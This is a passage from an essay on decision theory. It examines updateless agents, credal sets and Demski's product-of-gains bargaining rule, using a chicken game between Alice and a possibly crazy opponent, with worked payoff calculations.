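It is hard to say which evidence Alice should update on. The records and the dare are both evidence about how common crazy opponents are, but if she also let the dare count in favour of the members with high values of p, normal opponents would dare in order to change her mind. Demski thinks some condition must determine what to update on, but he has not found it. Alice could sensibly start by admitting only evidence that her opponent could not have arranged.

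### Bargaining among the members

Demski also suggests that an agent could treat its hypotheses as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will ask about the same toss five times, and the agent starts with $500. After paying k times, the agent has 500 + 10,000k dollars if the coin landed heads and 500 − 100k if it landed tails. Demski multiplies the two amounts instead of averaging them, as in John Nash's theory of bargaining between people who get nothing unless they agree. The agent therefore pays twice and then stops, because the product is 20,500 × 300, or 6.15 million, for two payments and 6.1 million for three.

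His later essay, *Geometric UDT* (2025), makes the fallback more realistic. If the hypotheses can't agree, each gets what it would get from an agent who updates in the ordinary way. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains over this fallback:

(U₁(policy) − U₁(fallback)) × (U₂(policy) − U₂(fallback)) × …

In Demski's example, an AI gives equal odds to two hypotheses, that humans value rainbows and that they value puppies. Each hypothesis also attaches value to what the AI would do if the other were true. Making rainbows in both cases is worth 200 on the rainbow hypothesis and 0 on the puppy hypothesis, an average of 100. Making whatever the evidence shows people want is worth 100 on the rainbow hypothesis and 90 on the puppy hypothesis, an average of 95. An ordinary updateless AI would therefore make rainbows even after clear evidence that people want puppies.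 Demski's rule prevents this, because making rainbows in both cases would leave the puppy hypothesis 90 below its fallback.

Demski's parties are hypotheses within a single prior, and he says in the discussion below the essay that he is not relying on the kind of value uncertainty that infra-Bayesianism would represent with sets. If two members of Alice's set bargain instead, with p at 0.05 and 0.3, she swerves under his rule. If she updated, she would swerve once her opponent dared, so the fallback is worth −1 on both members. Switching to daring would gain 0.5 on one member and lose 2 on the other, so no deal would benefit both. Demski acknowledges that his rule does badly when hypotheses are opposed in this way.

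A different fallback would give a different answer. If each member would otherwise get its less favoured policy, worth −1 on the first and −3 on the second, the product is greatest when a fair coin decides between the policies. In *Multi-Bayesian Statistical Decision Theory*, Weerahandi and Zidek (1981) had already used a product of this kind for groups whose members have different priors or preferences. They also found that the best joint decision may be random when the differences are large enough. Alice's set doesn't determine which fallback to use, so bargaining replaces indeterminacy about the policy with indeterminacy about the fallback.

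Randomising can do better than a compromise between the two simple policies if her opponent foresees the probabilities she uses but not the result. Suppose his payoffs mirror hers, and she plans to dare with probability 0.2 when he dares. A normal opponent would lose 2 on average by daring and 1 by swerving, so he swerves. Against a crazy opponent she gets (0.2 × −10) + (0.8 × −1) = −2.8. The policy is therefore worth −2.8p, or between −0.14 and −0.84, and beats both simple policies on every member of the set. If he can also foresee the result, as the perfect predictor of the original game presumably could, he dares exactly when she will swerve, and randomising gains her nothing.

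### Leaving the choice open

Alice might want to postpone her choice, since she may think of a better principle for setting p. But her opponent moves first, and his move depends on what she would do if forced to choose. If she would then reason like an ordinary agent, she would swerve, so postponing the decision has the same effect as adopting a policy of swerving.

Alternatively, she could keep her existing policy unless it is impermissible under her revised credal set. She would then keep daring, which is permissible under maximality when p ranges from 0.05 to 0.3, and no normal opponent could exploit her by making her think of crazy opponents. A credal set therefore removes the conflict between Macé and colleagues' two conditions in this case, if we require only that her policy be permissible under her revised opinion, rather than best.

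The drawback is that the wider her set, the harder it is for a discovery to change her policy. If she admitted every p from 0.05 to 0.95, she would keep daring even though daring could be worth as little as −9.5. Her choice would also depend on the order in which she thought of the hypotheses. Another agent with the same set who had thought of the crazy type first might have started with a policy of swerving, and she would keep it for the same reason. This rule gives the most influence to whatever an agent decided when she had thought of the fewest hypotheses, which open-minded updatelessness was supposed to prevent.
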